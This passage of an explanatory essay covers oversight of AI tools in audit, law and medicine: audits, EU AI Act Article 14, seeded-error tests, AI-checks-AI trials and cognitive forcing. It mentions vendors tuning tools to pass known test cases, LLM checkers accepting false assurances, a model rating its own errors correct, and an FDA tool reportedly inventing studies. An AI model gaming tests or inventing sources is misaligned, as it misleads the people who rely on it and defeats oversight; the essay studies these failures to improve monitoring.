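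A vendor can notice patterns that no single customer can, such as forty firms each reporting that the tool misread one renewal option. But those reports depend on reviewers noticing the errors, and confidentiality may stop firms from sending the leases. Vendors also have an incentive to test their tools on documents the tools handle well. Outside researchers, rather than the vendor, exposed the weak sepsis model.

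Independent AI auditors are supposed to fill this gap. They can test a tool on cases the vendor has never seen, examine how the vendor handles updates, and check whether users know the tool's limits. Their findings depend on their access. An auditor who can only send questions to a model may find that it misreads leases but be unable to tell why, or whether last month's version did the same. Any certificate an auditor issues also goes out of date when the vendor changes the model.

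A certificate has little effect unless someone insists on seeing it. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so an outsider can't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law.

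Medical devices have a stricter system. In the European Union, the makers of most AI medical devices need approval from a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to assess products. The maker still pays for the assessment. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone until 2010, although the notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits, and PIP hid the evidence before they arrived. Similarly, an AI vendor that knows the test cases could tune its tool to pass them, so whoever audits the tool should keep some cases secret.

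Professional regulators have more power over the people who sign off on the work, because they can end a career. But they usually review work after it is finished and see only a small part of it.

Regulators have started using AI themselves. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether many AI medical devices can go on sale, gave its staff an LLM tool called Elsa for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects. CNN reported the following month that, according to some employees, Elsa had invented studies. The FDA's commissioner said he had not heard those concerns and that using the tool was optional. An agency with thousands of pages to read has good reasons to want such help, but its LLM may make the same errors as a similar one that a company used to draft its application.

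### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The best-known law regulating AI across many industries is the European Union's AI Act. It has rules for high-risk systems, which it treats as serious risks to health, safety or basic rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires vendors to supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them.

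Vendors must also enable those people to "remain aware" that they may tend to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they know of no earlier EU legal provision that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

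Even then, Article 14 will cover only some of the professions' tools. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI medical devices count as high-risk, including software that reads scans or supports clinical decisions. A general chatbot that a doctor consults may not, because the medical device rules depend on the maker's intended purpose for the product. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists AI that assists judges as high-risk. Tools that read leases for auditors or research cases for lawyers generally fall outside both categories.

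Article 14 also puts the duty on the vendor, although much of the problem arises where people use the tool. A vendor can add a warning to the screen, but it can't stop a hospital from giving a radiologist too many scans. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement should include making those people aware of automation bias.

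Awareness may not achieve much anyway, since training on AI did not fully protect the physicians in the first Pakistani trial. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that vendors will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They add that a vendor could instead warn people so often that they overrule correct answers. The vendor would have met its duty, but the false overrides would harm the hospital and its patients.

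Oversight requirements will be difficult to enforce. One wrong approval doesn't prove over-reliance, because careful reviewers miss errors too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps for signs of inattention. Time stamps would reveal that a doctor approved a file in 1.2 seconds, but an auditor who spent ten minutes reading the wrong clause would appear attentive.

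The sixth premise is therefore wrong about invented citations but fairly strong for audits, compliance and contracts, where outsiders rarely see a given piece of work in time to correct it. Medicine is somewhere in between, because patients and later doctors notice some mistakes and regulators test many of the tools before sale, but nobody routinely repeats the doctor's review. Since firms see the errors and regulators have the power, the most promising arrangement is probably for regulators to make firms measure how well their reviewers check.

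### Seeding known errors

Airports already measure how often baggage screeners catch threats. Software called threat image projection inserts fictitious images of guns and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags. After the screener flags or misses the threat, a message explains that it was a test. Managers learn the catch rate from these tests instead of waiting for real threats.

An audit firm could do the same with the lease table. Someone would make a copy, change some correct entries to wrong ones, keep a list of the changes and give the copy to the auditor. The person who planted the errors would correct all of them, including the ones the auditor missed, before anyone signed.

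Suppose the firm plants 50 errors and the auditor finds 30:

estimated catch rate = seeded errors found / seeded errors planted = 30/50 = 60%

With only 50 planted errors, chance can change the catch rate considerably. If auditors find 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of the plausible range, runs from about 46% to 72%. If they find 120 of 200, it runs from about 53% to 67%. A firm that planted 50 errors each year and saw the catch rate fall from 60% to 50% couldn't tell whether its auditors had become less careful or had just been unlucky.

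The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If the auditor found 12 real errors while looking through the same table, then

estimated real errors = real errors found × (seeded errors planted / seeded errors found) = 12 × 50/30 = 20

About eight real errors would therefore remain in the table. Given the range for the catch rate, the number could be from about 5 to 14, and the true uncertainty is wider because 12 is also a small number.

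This calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which they often won't be. Suppose the auditor found 28 of the 40 obvious planted errors, such as a lease that ends before it starts, but only two of the ten subtle ones, such as a plausible renewal option that the lease doesn't contain. The auditor caught 60% of the planted errors overall, but if four-fifths of the tool's real errors are subtle, the auditor will catch only about 30% of the real ones. Firms should therefore plant copies of mistakes that the tool has actually made, though they can copy only those that someone has noticed.

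Seeding also makes errors more common, which makes people better at finding them. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If the table has eight real errors, planting 50 more raises the share of wrong rows from 2% to about 14%. Planting two per table raises it only to 2.5%, but the firm would need 25 tables to reach 50 planted errors.

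A firm should also delete some correct entries, because wrong entries alone don't test whether the auditor notices what is missing. It should count how often the auditor overrides correct entries too, since an auditor who marked every row as wrong would find all 50 errors.

Even a good score covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried banned items past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester had a fake bomb taped to his back, which practice with X-rays of bags would not have helped screeners find. The equivalent in an audit is a side agreement left out of the file.

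Despite these problems, firms would learn much more from seeding errors than from asking auditors whether they check carefully. Seeding also gives bored reviewers something to find. Regulators could supply the errors so that firms couldn't choose easy ones. Hospitals would have to be more careful, using old cases or revealing each planted error before the doctor could act on it.

### Using AI to check AI

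Other AI models can also be used to flag where reviewers should look. Qazi and colleagues tested this in their trial of warning signals. They gave 72 physicians six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three cases.

One group saw only the advice. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. The rating was the average from three models made by different companies. According to Qazi and colleagues' registered plan, the light turned red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above, and green only if all three models gave 100% confidence.

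Physicians who received the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The signals are one of the few remedies for automation bias that have worked in a randomised trial with doctors. The physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show how much the other models' ratings contributed.

The signals may also work less well on a model's own mistakes than on the errors the researchers added on purpose. Under the registered plan, one of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the model that had written the advice. GPT-5.1 had no particular tendency to make the added errors, but a model will often rate its own mistakes as correct, and models from other companies sometimes make the same ones. Doctors might also stop reading advice with a green light, and a 75-minute trial can't test for that.

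AI checkers can become complacent in much the same way as people. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had LLMs look for security flaws in computer code using notes from an analysis program. Some of the notes were false assurances that the code contained a safety check, and others were false alarms that a check was missing. The LLMs had the code and could have tested either claim.

The share of real flaws that the LLMs detected was up to 19 percentage points lower with false assurances than with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the LLMs tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Similarly, the AI's omissions misled the British breast screening readers more than its false alarms did.

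Liu and Gao found that telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Their best instruction worked at first and then failed on new code. Having the model verify each note in a separate step, then showing it which notes had failed, helped more. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained only half as much, and that gain could be due to chance.

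The study covered only short pieces of code, so the figures may not carry over to leases or scans. But it suggests that a chain of AI checkers is weakest where one model accepts another's report without checking it. For example, a second model may accept the first model's report that a lease has no renewal option, and the auditor then sees two matching answers. An audit firm should have the second model search the lease for renewal options before it receives the first model's answer.

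### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The same precaution can help people. A system can make users think before they can accept its advice, for example by having them record their own answer first or by making them wait. Researchers call this cognitive forcing.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several cognitive forcing methods on a task in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and choose a replacement. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its advice with a simple explanation, and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. They chose the right ingredient in 8% of these cases with the simple explanation and 27% with cognitive forcing, compared with 49% for people without AI. Cognitive forcing therefore undid only part of the harm from bad advice, and people found the system more complex when it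 was used.

Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was greatest among people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

The difficulty with experts may be that they stick to their first answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. The results below are for the findings with the clearest right answers.

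| When the radiologists saw the AI's answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 96% | 62% |
| After deciding | 94% | 66% |

These differences are small, and with so few radiologists they could be due to chance. But the radiologists who decided first changed their answer in only about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90% across all findings), so they avoided some of its errors but also lost some of its benefit. They also considered it less useful than the other group did.

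Deciding first took no extra time in that study. It probably took longer in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where clinicians who answered first averaged 688 seconds per case and those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 631. The gap could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six clinicians who had not followed the instructions. All six were in the group that had to answer first, which suggests that some busy professionals will skip the step if they can.

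Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first also scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Deciding before seeing the AI's analysis therefore makes the least sense when the AI is good, because it protects people from rare errors but makes them slower to accept advice that is usually right. It makes more sense when the tool is unproven or a missed error would do serious harm.

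Deciding first on all 400 leases would mean reading every one without the table, which would make buying the tool pointless. The firm could instead ask the auditor to read 20 leases chosen at random before opening the table. At ten minutes each, that takes a little over three hours, and it gives the firm a small sample of the tool's real errors to plant in next year's test.
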